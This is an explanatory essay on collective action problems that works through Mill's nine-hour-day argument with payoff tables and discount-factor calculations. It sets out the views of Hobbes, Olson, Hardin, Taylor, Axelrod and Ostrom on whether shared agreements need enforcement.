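# Collective action failures: why workers with a shared goal may need enforceable agreements to reach it

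## Why no worker shortens the day alone

A group has a collective action problem when all its members would gain if everyone did their part, but they fail to do so when acting separately. Fishermen who empty a sea they all live from have this problem, and so do residents who would all enjoy a park that none of them will pay for. In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they shared, since each would see that the project would fail if he dropped out, but that a thousand neighbours would hardly manage it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson developed a general theory of the problem in 1965, and economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied it since. They still disagree over the remedy, especially over whether people who already want the same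 thing need somebody with the power to punish those who don't do their part.

### Mill's argument

In *Principles of Political Economy*, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill supposed that cutting the factory day from ten hours to nine would benefit workers, because they would earn as much or nearly as much, and that workers generally believed this. He argued that they still wouldn't get the shorter day unless they bound themselves to one another to keep to it, though some people would expect it to come about by itself because everyone concerned wanted it.

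The argument comes from a chapter on the limits of government that mostly argues for keeping government out. Mill thought laisser-faire (leaving people to run their own affairs) should be "the general practice", and that anyone recommending interference had to make a strong case for it. One of his main reasons was that people understand their own interests better than officials do, and care about them more. In some of the exceptions he discusses, the law steps in because it has grounds to doubt a person's judgment. For example, he wanted the law to be very wary of upholding contracts for life, because someone who signs young may have no real idea what he is agreeing to. A law setting a nine-hour day would instead accept the workers' opinion of their own interest and "give effect to that judgment". Mill thought political economists had paid too little attention to cases of this kind. The distinction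 matters because the standard complaint against laws on working hours is that they treat grown men as children, and that complaint doesn't apply to a law whose only purpose is to get the workers what they have already decided they want.

Workers who want a nine-hour day may need the law's help to get it. If one worker leaves after nine hours while everyone around him works ten, either no employer will have him or he will lose a tenth of his wages. Even if he is convinced that shorter hours are good for his class, he has good reason to stay for the tenth hour unless he is confident that all or most of the others will leave when he does.

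Mill thought that even an agreement among all the workers would fail unless the opinion of other workers enforced it about as strictly as a law would. Once nearly everyone works nine hours, and hourly pay has risen to match, a worker who stays on for a tenth hour gets "ten hours' wages for nine hours' work, and an hour's wages besides". His gain from breaking the agreement also grows as more of the others keep to it.

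Mill thought that if a large majority kept to nine hours, workers as a class would have most of the benefit, and those who preferred to work harder and earn more could do so. He wished for this outcome, and thought the best way to reach it would be a quiet change in the custom of the trade, with everybody free to deviate. But he doubted that it would last. Too many would probably want the tenth hour at the new, better rate, and as their number grew the others would have to follow. Those who had chosen long hours for the extra money would end up working them for the old wage. The solution might then be for the workers to turn their agreement into "an engagement under penalty" by consenting to have the law enforce it.

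Mill hedged this heavily. He thought it was a question of fact, with an answer that could vary from case to case, whether a trade could cut its hours without cutting wages or pricing its goods out of some of their markets. He used the nine-hour day as an illustration, and said that he was not speaking in favour of a nine-hours law, that nobody in Britain had ever demanded one, and that he would not recommend one "in present circumstances". It is a little uncertain which circumstances he meant, because he first published the book in 1848 and kept revising it up to a seventh edition, which HET Website's *Major Works of John Stuart Mill* dates to 1871, so the wording of the passage may be much later than 1848.

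One of the chapter's two further illustrations is a scheme for settling colonies, which Mill took from a Mr Wakefield. New settlers tended to grab as much land as they could, and labourers left their jobs early to farm for themselves. This scattered the population and left nobody to hire for roads or irrigation. Wakefield wanted to put a fairly high price on unclaimed land, so that labourers would have to work for wages for some years before they could buy it. Mill argued that every settler would gain if all showed this restraint, but that nobody would gain by practising it alone, since a man whose neighbours have a thousand acres each does himself no good by stopping at fifty. The reasoning is the same as in the factory case, except that there Mill supposed the workers themselves were convinced that shorter hours would benefit them. He made no such claim about the emigrants, whose craving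 for land he described as almost an instinct. Wakefield and Mill had decided on their behalf that waiting was good for them. A law like that comes close to overruling people's judgment, which the nine-hours law was supposed to avoid.

Mill's other illustration is the criminal law. Everybody is better off if nobody robs or cheats, yet no one gains by refraining from robbery while everyone else is free to rob him. Mill said that if "each is the best judge of his own interest" were a good objection to the nine-hours law, it would also be an objection to laws against theft, and to having a government at all. This argument works well against anyone who thinks that agreeing on the general interest is enough to make people act on it. It is less clear that a man who stays an extra hour at the loom has much in common with a thief, and some arithmetic helps clarify the comparison.

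### The same case in numbers

Suppose a ten-hour day pays 10 units, or 1 unit an hour. If everyone in the trade works nine hours, a day's pay stays at 10, as Mill assumed, so the hourly rate rises to 10/9, or about 1.11. Mill gives no mechanism for the rise in this passage, but the natural explanation is that employers competing for fewer hours of labour have to pay more for each. Suppose also that a worker would give up 0.5 units, half an old hour's pay, for the free hour. The trade is large, so one worker's choice has no visible effect on the rate.

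If all work ten hours, each gets 10 in pay. If all work nine, each gets 10 in pay plus a free hour worth 0.5, or 10.5. A worker who works nine hours while the others work ten gets 9 in pay plus the free hour, or 9.5. A worker who works ten while the others work nine gets ten hours' pay at the higher hourly rate, or 11.11.

| One worker's choice | If the others work ten hours | If the others work nine hours |
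|---|---|---|
| He works ten hours | 10 | 11.11 |
| He works nine hours | 9.5 | 10.5 |

These quantities are Mill's. The 9 units are the pay of a man who has lost a tenth of his income, and the 11.11 units are a full day's wage plus an hour's wage.

If the others work ten hours, our worker does better with ten (10 against 9.5). If they work nine, he still does better with ten (11.11 against 10.5). Ten hours is therefore his dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for him whatever the others do. Every other worker faces the same table, so they all work ten hours and get 10 each, when they could each have had 10.5 if all had worked nine.

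That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only his own choice. A worker who goes home early alone lowers his payoff from 10 to 9.5. An equilibrium need not be good, and in this one everyone is worse off than if all worked nine hours. But all working nine hours is not an equilibrium, because any single worker can raise his payoff from 10.5 to 11.11 by staying longer.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do, yet all do worse when all break it than when all keep it. The name comes from a story about two arrested partners in crime whom the police question separately. If both keep quiet, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves three. Each prisoner shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever his partner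 does, so both confess and serve two years when they could have served one.

The table covers only the extremes, where the others all do the same thing. Mill was interested in the cases in between, which the example can cover if we assume that the hourly rate rises linearly with the share of workers on nine hours. When nine in ten work short hours, those working nine hours get 10.4 and those working ten get 11. The short-hours workers are still better off than under the old ten-hour day, and this is the situation in which Mill saw "no harm done". When half the trade works short hours, they get 10, the same as before the change. When only a fifth do, they get 9.7, which is worse than if nobody had proposed the change. In each case, a worker gains by switching to ten hours but leaves the rest slightly worse off, and the switching continues until everyone is back at 10.

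The dilemma arises only if the worker values the free hour, but at less than 1, an hour's pay at the old rate. If he valued it at nothing, he would gain nothing from a general nine-hour day. If he valued it at more than 1.11, he would go home after nine hours whatever the others did. Between 1 and 1.11, he would leave early if the others stayed late, and stay late if they left early. The assumption about wages matters more. If the hourly rate doesn't rise at all when everyone cuts his hours, a general nine-hour day pays 9. Adding 0.5 for the free hour makes it worth 9.5, which is less than the 10 the workers started with. They then have no shared interest in shorter hours, and a law that imposed them would do harm. With the free hour at 0.5, the change is worth making only if a day's pay stays above 9.5. Whether it would is the question of fact that Mill set aside, and reasoning about incentives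 can't answer it.

### What the example takes for granted

A "rational" person here is someone who chooses what best serves his own ends, which need not be selfish. A worker may want the extra 1.11 for his children's shoes or for his chapel, and the figures in the table would be the same. But the argument does rule out a very even concern for everyone in the trade. On Mill's supposition, employers pay about the same total in wages however long the day is, so the money for one man's tenth hour comes almost entirely from the other workers, in amounts too small for any of them to notice. He earns about 1 for the hour, and the others together lose about 1. To that extent, the comparison with theft is better than it looks. A worker who cared about each of his fellows as much as himself would go home, since he would give up 0.5 or 0.6 and they would gain about 1. One who cared about them half as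 much would be close to undecided. Most people favor their own household over strangers in another mill by more than that, which is all the argument requires.

The higher hourly rate is a public good, a benefit that reaches every member of a group whether or not they helped to provide it. Workers raise the rate by giving up the tenth hour's wages, and employers then pay it to everyone, including those who gave up nothing. The free hour is not a public good, because only the worker who takes it enjoys it. A worker who still works ten hours at the higher rate is a free rider, someone who benefits from a public good without contributing to it.

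Going by the table, it would not help if all the workers promised each other to stop after nine hours, because a promise by itself changes none of the four numbers. A man who breaks his word still gets 11.11, unless he would feel ashamed, which would lower his payoff. An agreement is enforceable if somebody has the power and the motive to penalize anyone who breaks it, and a large enough penalty makes nine hours the better choice. The enforcer may be the state, a union or the parties themselves. Mill allowed for this when he said that opinion might serve in place of law if it were strict enough. He was arguing for enforcement of some kind, of which an Act of Parliament is only the most obvious example.

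The table shows a single choice, although the same people work at the same factory every day. In it, each worker chooses his own hours, but Mill allowed that an employer might not hire a man who wanted to work nine, which changes the problem. It also leaves out the cost of enforcement and the question of who decides what the group wants.

Mill wrote only that there "might be no means" of getting the nine-hour day except a binding law. There are four positions on whether a group should be bound in this way. The first is that people will break an agreement as long as they gain by breaking it, and only a penalty will stop them. The second is that people who deal with each other repeatedly can keep an agreement without an outside enforcer, because anyone who breaks it loses the others' cooperation later. The third is that most people will do their part if they are confident that enough others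 will do theirs, so they need assurance more than force. The fourth is that binding everyone can do more harm than the problem it solves, because it overrides those who disagree and may commit the whole group to a mistake.

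## The case that agreements need penalties

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He thought people's natural passions pull them away from justice, fairness and mercy and towards partiality, pride and revenge. He concluded that a promise to behave well protects nobody unless some power can frighten people into keeping it.

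Mill reached much the same conclusion from milder assumptions. He thought people needed laws against theft even if they all agreed that theft was bad for them. His argument about workers requires only that they prefer 11.11 to 10.5, not that they be proud or vengeful.

In *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Michael Taylor pointed out that Hobbes in effect describes people who play the prisoner's dilemma only once, though Taylor also warned that this reading is too simple. Someone who cheats a stranger he will never see again has little to fear except the law, but people who meet every day may have other reasons not to cheat. The case for penalties is therefore strongest where people don't meet again, or where the group is so large that nobody notices what any one person does.

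### Why large groups fail

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that rational members of a large group won't act on their common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Many economists and political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person acts on his own.

Olson started from firms in a competitive market. All wheat farmers would like a higher price, and they could often get one if they all grew less. But a farmer who cuts only his own crop sells less wheat at the same price. Mill's workers face the same problem with their working hours, and Olson cited Mill's chapter in a footnote. The farmers might ask the government to keep the price up, but somebody has to pay for the lobbying, and each farmer would rather leave that to the others too.

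The theory rests on comparing one member's gain from a public good with the good's total cost. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its total cost, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. He gets F × V if the group has the good, so he will provide it alone only if F × V > C, or equivalently, F > C/V.

One of Olson's examples is property owners who want a tax rebate. If the rebate would save a district 1,000 in total and the campaign for it costs 100, C/V is one tenth. If five people own equal parts of the district, each would save 200, and any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If fifty people own equal parts, each would save 20, so none of them will spend 100 on the campaign, although together they would gain 900. But if one of the fifty owns enough to save 150, he will pay for the campaign and the other forty-nine will get their rebates free.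 Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might help to explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

Even a group with such a member will usually get less of the good than it should. A member who receives a tenth of the benefit stops spending once another dollar would bring the group less than $10, because his share would be less than $1. The group as a whole would gain from more spending until another dollar brought in only $1.

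As a group grows, each member's share shrinks, and it becomes less likely that even a handful of members could profitably provide the good between them. It also costs more to organize everybody. Olson divided groups into three types on this basis:

- In a privileged group, at least one member would gain by paying the whole cost himself, so the group will probably get the good.
- In an intermediate group, no member would gain by paying for everything, but there are few enough members for the others to notice if one stops contributing. He may keep paying for fear that they will stop as well. Olson thought that theory could not predict whether such a group would succeed.
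- In a latent group, there are so many members that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone, and nobody has a reason to contribute.

Olson argued that a member of a latent group can stop contributing without causing others to stop, because they can't notice the difference. One missing subscription doesn't visibly raise anybody else's. The member therefore has no reason to contribute out of fear that others will follow his example. Olson also thought it wouldn't help to ask everyone for a pledge that took effect only if nearly everyone signed. One man's signature would hardly ever determine whether the pledge took effect, so he could leave the signing to others. If the pledge required every signature, each man could refuse until the rest bribed him.

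A latent group therefore needs what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that individuals receive depending on whether they contributed. An incentive works only if it matters more to a member than his share of the cost.

His best evidence is taxation. He said that no major state in modern history had supported itself on voluntary contributions, even though states can draw on patriotism, the usefulness of law and order, and often a shared language or religion. This is strong evidence that voluntary contributions don't raise enough money, but it doesn't show that people would give nothing, or that taxpayers pay only because they fear the penalty. His evidence on small groups is weaker. In a large bank, for example, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others averaged 14. That fits the theory, but the difference could also arise because smaller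 groups finish their discussions sooner.

### Compulsion in unions

If a union wins higher wages or shorter hours, everyone in the workplace gets them, so they are public goods. Strikers normally give up their whole income until the employer comes to terms, while a worker who stays on the job earns at least as much as before and still shares in whatever the strikers win. Olson concluded that a large union couldn't rely on goodwill, and he thought large national unions had survived mainly because they could compel workers to join and to support strikes.

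The compulsion Olson had in mind came from the workers themselves. In a closed shop, the employer hires only union members. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the British social reformers whom Olson quotes, ridiculed the idea that the closed shop was a modern invention. They wrote that eighteenth-century craft clubs would never have let a non-member work at the trade. By the Webbs' own day, a riveter outside the union could no more get work in a Tyneside shipyard than occupy a house in Newcastle without paying local property tax. In New York, the shoemakers' 1805 constitution barred members from working for anyone who employed shoemakers from outside their society.

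The Webbs' comparison with property tax fits the argument well, because a worker who votes for compulsory membership may simply want everyone to pay for something that everyone gets, as a taxpayer does when he votes for a tax. Olson also reported a proposal, very similar to Mill's nine-hours law, that the law should forbid everyone in the bargaining unit to work once a majority votes to strike. The police would then enforce the strike, and the strikers would not need to use violence.

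Some unions used rewards as well. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, which began in 1851 and was the first large national union in Britain to last, gave its members sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits. American railway unions offered insurance when many companies refused to cover railwaymen. But Olson found only a few large unions that had supported themselves mainly by offering such benefits.

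The long history of the closed shop shows that unions wanted compulsory membership, but not that they would have collapsed without it. They may also have wanted it to keep competitors out of the trade, which can raise members' wages. Olson himself noted that unions used apprenticeship rules for this purpose. A better test of whether unions need compulsion is how many workers stay out when they can get the benefits a union wins without paying dues.

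### Voting to be bound

The political scientist Russell Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, restated the theory as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. He argued that both intermediate and latent groups face this dilemma and that they differ only statistically.

He also proved that if the members could vote on the outcome, the one in which all pay and all benefit would beat every other "realizable" outcome. In the nine-hours example, everyone prefers a general nine-hour day, worth 10.5, to a general ten-hour day, worth 10. A majority would also prefer it to a plan that let a quarter of the trade keep working ten hours, because that quarter would get 10.83 each but the other three quarters would get only 10.25.

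The example does contain an awkward case. If 48 percent work nine hours and 52 percent work ten, the majority on ten hours get 10.53, slightly more than 10.5. But those on nine hours get 9.98, less than they had before the change, so they would have no reason to go along with it. Hardin presumably meant to exclude such cases when he limited his theorem to realizable outcomes.

So a worker can vote for a nine-hours law and break a nine-hours promise without contradicting himself. When he votes, he is choosing between 10.5 and 10 for everybody, but at the factory he is choosing between 11.11 and 10.5 for himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives a similar example about pollution. A person may see no point in cutting his own emissions, yet live in a society that passes laws to make everyone cut theirs. If he supports such a law, he is right to ask the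 state to force him to do something he wouldn't do alone, provided the good is worth what he gives up.

### How large the penalty must be

When the others keep to nine hours, a worker who stays for the tenth gains 0.61 units a day. If he is certain to get caught, a fine of 0.62 is enough to stop him. But if he has a 1 in 20 chance of getting caught each time, he pays on average only a twentieth of the fine for each day he breaks the agreement. The fine then has to be more than 20 × 0.61, or 12.2 units, which is more than a day's pay. In general, the fine must exceed the gain from breaking the agreement divided by the chance of detection.

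This assumes that workers judge a risk by its average cost. Many would dread losing more than a day's pay, so a smaller fine would be enough to deter them. Fining the employer would also help, since it is much easier to detect a mill running for a tenth hour than one man who stays behind in it.

A penalty that is slightly too small can be worse than none. The gain from working the tenth hour is 0.5 when nobody else keeps the agreement and 0.61 when everybody else does. If the penalty costs an offender 0.55 on average, workers will join the agreement until about 45 percent are on nine hours. Those on nine hours then get 9.95, and those on ten get 10.5 but lose 0.55 in fines, which also leaves them with 9.95. Unless the fines are returned to the workers, all of them are worse off than they were with no agreement, when each had 10.

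A reward of more than 0.61 a day for going home on time would work as well as a fine, but somebody would have to pay it to every worker every day. If the money came from the workers, they would need compulsory dues, which have to be enforced with penalties. If a fine works, hardly anyone has to pay it. The workers who consent to it get their 10.5 and give up only the option of breaking the agreement.

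### Whether size is the problem

Olson's formula doesn't always support his claim that larger groups do worse. In the rebate example, the total saving stayed at 1,000 while more people shared it. Suppose instead that the district takes in more estates, each owner would save 150, and the campaign still costs 100. With 5,000 owners, the total benefit rises to 750,000. Each owner gets a tiny fraction of it, but would still gain by paying for the whole campaign himself, just as he would if there were only five owners. Larger groups do worse when they have to divide the same benefit into smaller shares, or when the good costs more to provide for more people. If neither is true, a larger group may do better, because it is more likely to include someone rich or keen enough to pay for everything.

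Olson conceded this in a footnote but thought it had almost no practical importance. He expected the goods that large groups want to cost far more than any one member's share of the benefit. Even if one member did pay, he added, the group would get very little of the good compared with what it needed, because that member would still buy only the amount that suited him, however many people joined. The second point is a good one, but the first is a guess about what large groups want, as Olson recognized. He refused to define every group that provides for itself as "small" because that would have made his claim impossible to disprove.

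In Mill's case, at least, the size of the trade does matter. When one man gives up his tenth hour, he loses about 1 unit of pay and the hourly rate rises slightly. The rise is worth about 1 unit to the whole trade however many workers there are, so in a larger trade he gets back less of what he gave up. If the hourly rate rises in proportion to the share of workers on nine hours, as the first section's figures assumed, a worker who breaks the agreement gains only 0.06 in a trade of two, 0.5 in a trade of ten and 0.61 in a trade of a thousand. Most of the temptation is therefore present with ten workers. In larger trades, the main differences are that his workmates are less likely to notice what he does and that they are harder to organize.

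### Who supplies the enforcement

A penalty helps everyone who wants the agreement kept, including those who did nothing to impose it. That makes enforcement a public good, and by Olson's reasoning the workers won't supply it. A man who reports his neighbour for working late makes an enemy, while the whole trade shares the benefit of the wages he protects. Mill's remedy has the same problem before it can take effect, because somebody has to get the law passed. By the same reasoning, it is as irrational for a mill hand to support a lobby for shorter hours as it is for a farmer to support one for higher prices.

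One reply is that enforcement can cost much less than the sacrifice it secures. Suppose a trade has 10,000 workers, and inspectors check one in twenty of them each day. If an inspector can make 50 checks a day and earns 10 units, the trade needs ten inspectors, who cost 100 units. That is 0.01 per worker, for an agreement worth 0.5 to each of them. A worker still gains nothing by paying his 0.01 voluntarily, so the problem remains. But he might contribute 0.01 out of a mild sense of duty, or to avoid his workmates' disapproval, when neither could ever persuade him to contribute 0.61. Laboratory experiments have since tested whether people will pay to punish free riders.

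The enforcer may also have private motives for enforcing the agreement. In a passage Olson quotes, Hume argued that magistrates have an immediate interest in the welfare of any considerable part of their subjects, and no interest in letting one man's failure spoil a common project. An official who lives on his salary also has a motive to enforce. In large companies, most attempts to throw out bad management come from people who want to run the company themselves, and the other shareholders benefit from their ambition. But private motives can also work against the agreement. A worker who faces a fine of 12.2 would pay an inspector almost that much to look the other way, and the inspector earns only 10 a day, so someone has to watch the inspectors too.

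Unorganized workers have nobody to enforce membership in a large union. Olson argued that a few workers in a small shop can get around this by forming a union voluntarily, as small groups sometimes do, and then making membership compulsory and expanding or merging with other unions. He thought this fitted the American record, in which local unions appeared in trades with small workplaces, such as printing and shoemaking, more than half a century before lasting national unions did.

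This account of how a union could grow is reasonable, but it means the first members kept an agreement before anyone could punish them for breaking it. Hobbes has a similar difficulty on a larger scale. If covenants without the sword are only words, it is hard to see how people could make the covenant that first gives someone the power to enforce covenants.

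## The case that repeated dealings can hold an agreement

David Hume's account of promises suggests a way out of this difficulty. He imagined two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together, but the man whose corn ripens second won't help today because he doubts that his neighbour will help him tomorrow. Each works alone, and both lose their harvests. Hume thought people overcome this problem by noticing that they will need each other again. A man then helps his neighbour, even without feeling any kindness towards him, because he expects the neighbour to return the favour in the hope of getting another. If he breaks a promise, nobody will trust him again. People could fear this penalty before they had a government, because it needs no magistrate to enforce it.

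Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, built a theory of what happens when the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely. He thought that a dilemma played only once had little to do with anything important in real life, where most public goods need contributions again and again. The book revises his *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), in which he argued against the view that people need a state because they won't provide public goods voluntarily.

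### When keeping the agreement pays

The result depends on how much people care about the future. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A worker with a discount factor of 0.9 values 10 units next period as much as 9 units now. His factor may be low because he is impatient or because he may not be there next period.

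Suppose each worker in the nine-hours example goes home after nine hours as long as everybody did so the day before, and a single breach sends the whole trade back to ten hours for good. A worker who keeps the agreement gets 10.5 every day. If he breaks it, he gets 11.11 on the first day and 10 on every day after that. Writing d for his discount factor, he does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

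10.5/(1 − d) ≥ 11.11 + 10d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to

d ≥ (11.11 − 10.5)/(11.11 − 10) = 0.55.

A worker who breaks the agreement gains 0.61 once and loses 0.5 a day afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.55, those later losses are worth 0.61 to him on the day he decides, which equals his gain. Taylor derived the same condition for a group of any size.

A worker would fail this test only if they preferred 5.5 units today to 10 tomorrow, and hardly anyone is that impatient.

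The condition is harder to meet when a breach is discovered late. If a breach goes unseen for five periods, the worker collects 11.11 five times before his pay falls to 10. The condition becomes d⁵ ≥ 0.55, so his discount factor has to be at least about 0.89. If he stays late every day and has a 1 in 20 chance of discovery each time, as in the earlier example of fines, the factor has to be at least 0.96. If the others never find out, no factor below 1 is high enough.

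Even 0.96 isn't very demanding as a daily discount factor for someone who expects to stay at the mill for years, but it matters much more for someone who may leave soon. A worker with a one in ten chance of leaving each week has a weekly discount factor of at most 0.9. He will keep the agreement if a breach takes five weeks to discover, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59, but not if it takes six, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53. Better monitoring could therefore persuade him to keep the agreement even without fines. Such delays would also matter among AI developers if one could train a model for months before its rivals knew.

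### What the folk theorem allows

Game theorists have a general result of this kind, which they call the folk theorem because it was widely known among them before anyone published a proof. If players meet indefinitely, can see what the others do, and care enough about the future, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than the worst payoff the others could force on him. In the mill, the worst the others can do to a worker, short of fining or shunning him, is to work ten hours themselves, which leaves him with 10. A general nine-hour day gives everyone 10.5, so it can be an equilibrium under these conditions.

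Repeated dealings can also sustain many worse arrangements. The trade could work nine hours on Saturdays and ten on every other day. Or a quarter of the workers could stay on ten hours permanently, for a payoff of 10.83 each, while the rest worked nine and got 10.25. Those on nine hours might well resent this, but they would go along with it if they all believed that one more defection would return everyone to a payoff of 10, and if their discount factor was at least 0.70. Everyone working ten hours forever is also always an equilibrium, since a worker who goes home early alone only loses pay. The theorem therefore proves that an agreement can hold without an outside enforcer, but not that it will.

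Taylor showed that part of a group can keep contributing while everyone else free-rides, but only if losing one more contributor would make others stop. This creates a new conflict, because every worker would rather be in the quarter that keeps working long hours. He compared it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A worker might try to commit himself to long hours early and leave the sacrifice to the rest.

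He also found that tolerance can destroy a general agreement. If every worker is willing to overlook one man working late, any one man can do so indefinitely without risk, and he will. So at least some workers must be ready to abandon the agreement over a single breach, which makes it very fragile in a large trade. Suppose each of 1,000 workers has one chance in 1,000 of staying late on any given day, through a mistake or some trouble at home. There is then a 63 percent chance that somebody will stay late on the first day, so the nine-hour day will probably end that day.

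### Punishing the right person

In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1981) asked when pairs of self-interested people would cooperate without a central authority. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he described two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both. It responds to a breach at once, resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does, and harms nobody outside the pair.

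That last advantage disappears in the mill. As Taylor noted, all the tournament games had two players, whereas a man who stays late lowers everybody's wages slightly. If his workmates respond by working ten hours too, they hurt each other as much as they hurt him. In a trade of 1,000, the workers together lose about 500 units a day by going back to ten hours to punish someone who gained 0.61.

A group would do better with a penalty that falls only on the offender. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) discussed extensions of his two-player model, including one that lets players offer hostages, meaning anything valuable that they would lose if they didn't do their part.

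### Villages that police themselves

*Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, examines groups of farmers who had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. Each household would gain by taking more than its share, but all would lose if every household did. Some of her best evidence comes from Margaret McKean's study of three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka.

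Households in these villages farmed their own plots but took timber, thatch, fodder and firewood from mountain land the village held in common. The headman decided when people could start harvesting each product. The mountain was closed at all other times, so anyone who went there then was obviously breaking the rules. Most villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the land daily in pairs on horseback. In some places this was one of the most prestigious jobs a young man could have, and in others all the eligible men took turns. One village had no detectives and let anybody report an offence.

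The penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. For an occasional breach, a detective would quietly demand cash and sake for his own entertainment. The offender also lost whatever he had cut, his tools and his horse, and had to pay the village a fine to get the tools and horse back. The fine ranged from very low to extremely high, depending partly on how readily he made amends. For the worst offences, the village could ostracize a person completely or banish him.

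The detectives also had to use judgment. One of them found thirty people, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises in a closed part of the mountain. They thought the headman had set the opening date too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but had them give the money to the local school instead of the usual sake.

Surviving records of fines from Castellón, an irrigated district in eastern Spain, give an idea of how much policing an agreement like this can need. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. Ostrom estimated that roughly 1,000 irrigators together had about 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, and that the records show about 200 instances, or 0.8 percent. The guards must have missed some, but the rate would still be low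 if they had missed three in every four.

Ostrom concluded that even where people share a norm of keeping agreements, "reputation and shared norms are insufficient by themselves". If they were sufficient, the farmers would not have needed to pay for guards. There was plenty of enforcement in all of these cases, but no outside authority took part in it day to day. Ostrom agrees with Hobbes that agreements need enforcement, but disagrees about who has to provide it.

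Ostrom's cases also help explain who will enforce an agreement, because the people who caught offenders benefited from doing so. The Japanese detectives got sake and prestige, and in Castellón the accuser received a third of the fine. Under some rules, monitoring took almost no effort. When irrigators take turns, the next man is already waiting by the canal and has good reason to notice if the man ahead of him runs over his time. She added that people who monitor learn how many of the others are complying, which they need to know to decide whether to keep complying themselves.

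She summed up what the lasting arrangements had in common in eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules on what people take and what they contribute suit local conditions.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties are graduated according to the seriousness and context of the offence.
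6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Larger systems have several levels of organization, with smaller groups inside bigger ones.

Ostrom called the list speculative and didn't claim that any of the principles was necessary. She thought the cases proved that this sort of self-government was feasible, not that it was likely. She had picked them because they had lasted, and the features they share may also have been common among groups that failed. The seventh principle also shows that the state gave the villages some help, at least by leaving them alone.

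Even so, these groups come close to what Mill had in mind when he said opinion might take the place of law if it were about as strict. Workers can impose harsh penalties without the state, such as banishment or a strike against an employer who runs longer hours. But most of the fines in Castellón were tiny, a few pennies at most, even though the rules permitted much larger ones. The system was strict because checks were frequent. Ostrom reckoned that about a third of the irrigators encountered a guard in a year, and everyone would hear about an offence. Mill may have been right that enforcement must be strict, but it can be strict with small penalties if offenders can expect to be caught.

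### Where repeated dealings fall short

The threat to go back to ten hours has a weakness that the earlier calculation leaves out. Once somebody has broken the agreement and the trade is on ten hours again, everyone gets 10 and would rather have 10.5. They could meet and agree to start afresh, which game theorists call renegotiation. If workers expect this, the threat won't deter them from breaking the agreement.

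The punishment doesn't have to last forever. One day on ten hours is too short, because the offender loses only 0.5 after gaining 0.61. Two days are enough if his discount factor is at least about 0.71. But the whole trade would have to work ten hours on both days, even though it could call off the punishment at any moment. A fine works better here because the people who receive it, like the detective who wanted his sake, have no reason to let the offender off.

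Some evidence also suggests that forgiveness does less damage than the theory implies. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in Yamanaka broke the rules, sneaking onto the commons at night and cutting trees that were too large. The violators stole only out of desperation, and witnesses kept quiet because they sympathized and were confident that it wouldn't last. The commons survived. Ostrom had never come across a group in which one breach made everyone else abandon the rules for good. An agreement that ended at the first breach would hardly have lasted a week in Castellón, where the books record a theft about every other day.

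Repeated dealings can explain why a group stays in a good equilibrium better than they can explain how it got there. Taylor argued that two sufficiently patient players would end up cooperating, because neither would expect the other to choose permanent defection when both preferred something else. This is plausible for two people, but each of 1,000 workers would have to trust that the others had drawn the same conclusion. The workers can hold a meeting, as 84 irrigators near Valencia did in 1435 to approve their regulations, but many of those rules were already customary. Ostrom admitted that the origins of her oldest cases were lost, and that creating a new institution is itself a collective action problem.

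Group size and turnover are the most serious limits for factory workers. Hume thought that people lose sight of their interest in keeping the rules as a society grows, because the harm from any one breach becomes more remote. Taylor agreed that conditional cooperation gets harder in larger groups, and thought this mattered more than Olson's argument about each member's share of the benefit. The 1,000 households of Castellón show that a group can be fairly large if its rules bring the right people face to face, and larger systems can divide the work among smaller groups. But the farmers in Ostrom's cases lived side by side for generations and expected their children to inherit the land. They also controlled who could join. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an outsider who bought land got no right to the common pasture unless the existing members admitted him. Mill hands can't keep outsiders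 out unless they control hiring. If they all agree to stop after nine hours, their employer can hire people from the next town who aren't part of the agreement.

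## The case that workers need assurance more than force

Hobbes and Taylor disagreed about who must enforce agreements, but both started from people who would gain by breaking an agreement that everyone else keeps. Mill's example doesn't always fit that description. He said that a law would give each worker "a guarantee that his competitors will pursue the same course". That guarantee helps a worker who wants to go home after nine hours but is afraid of being the only one, though not a worker who would stay late whatever the others did.

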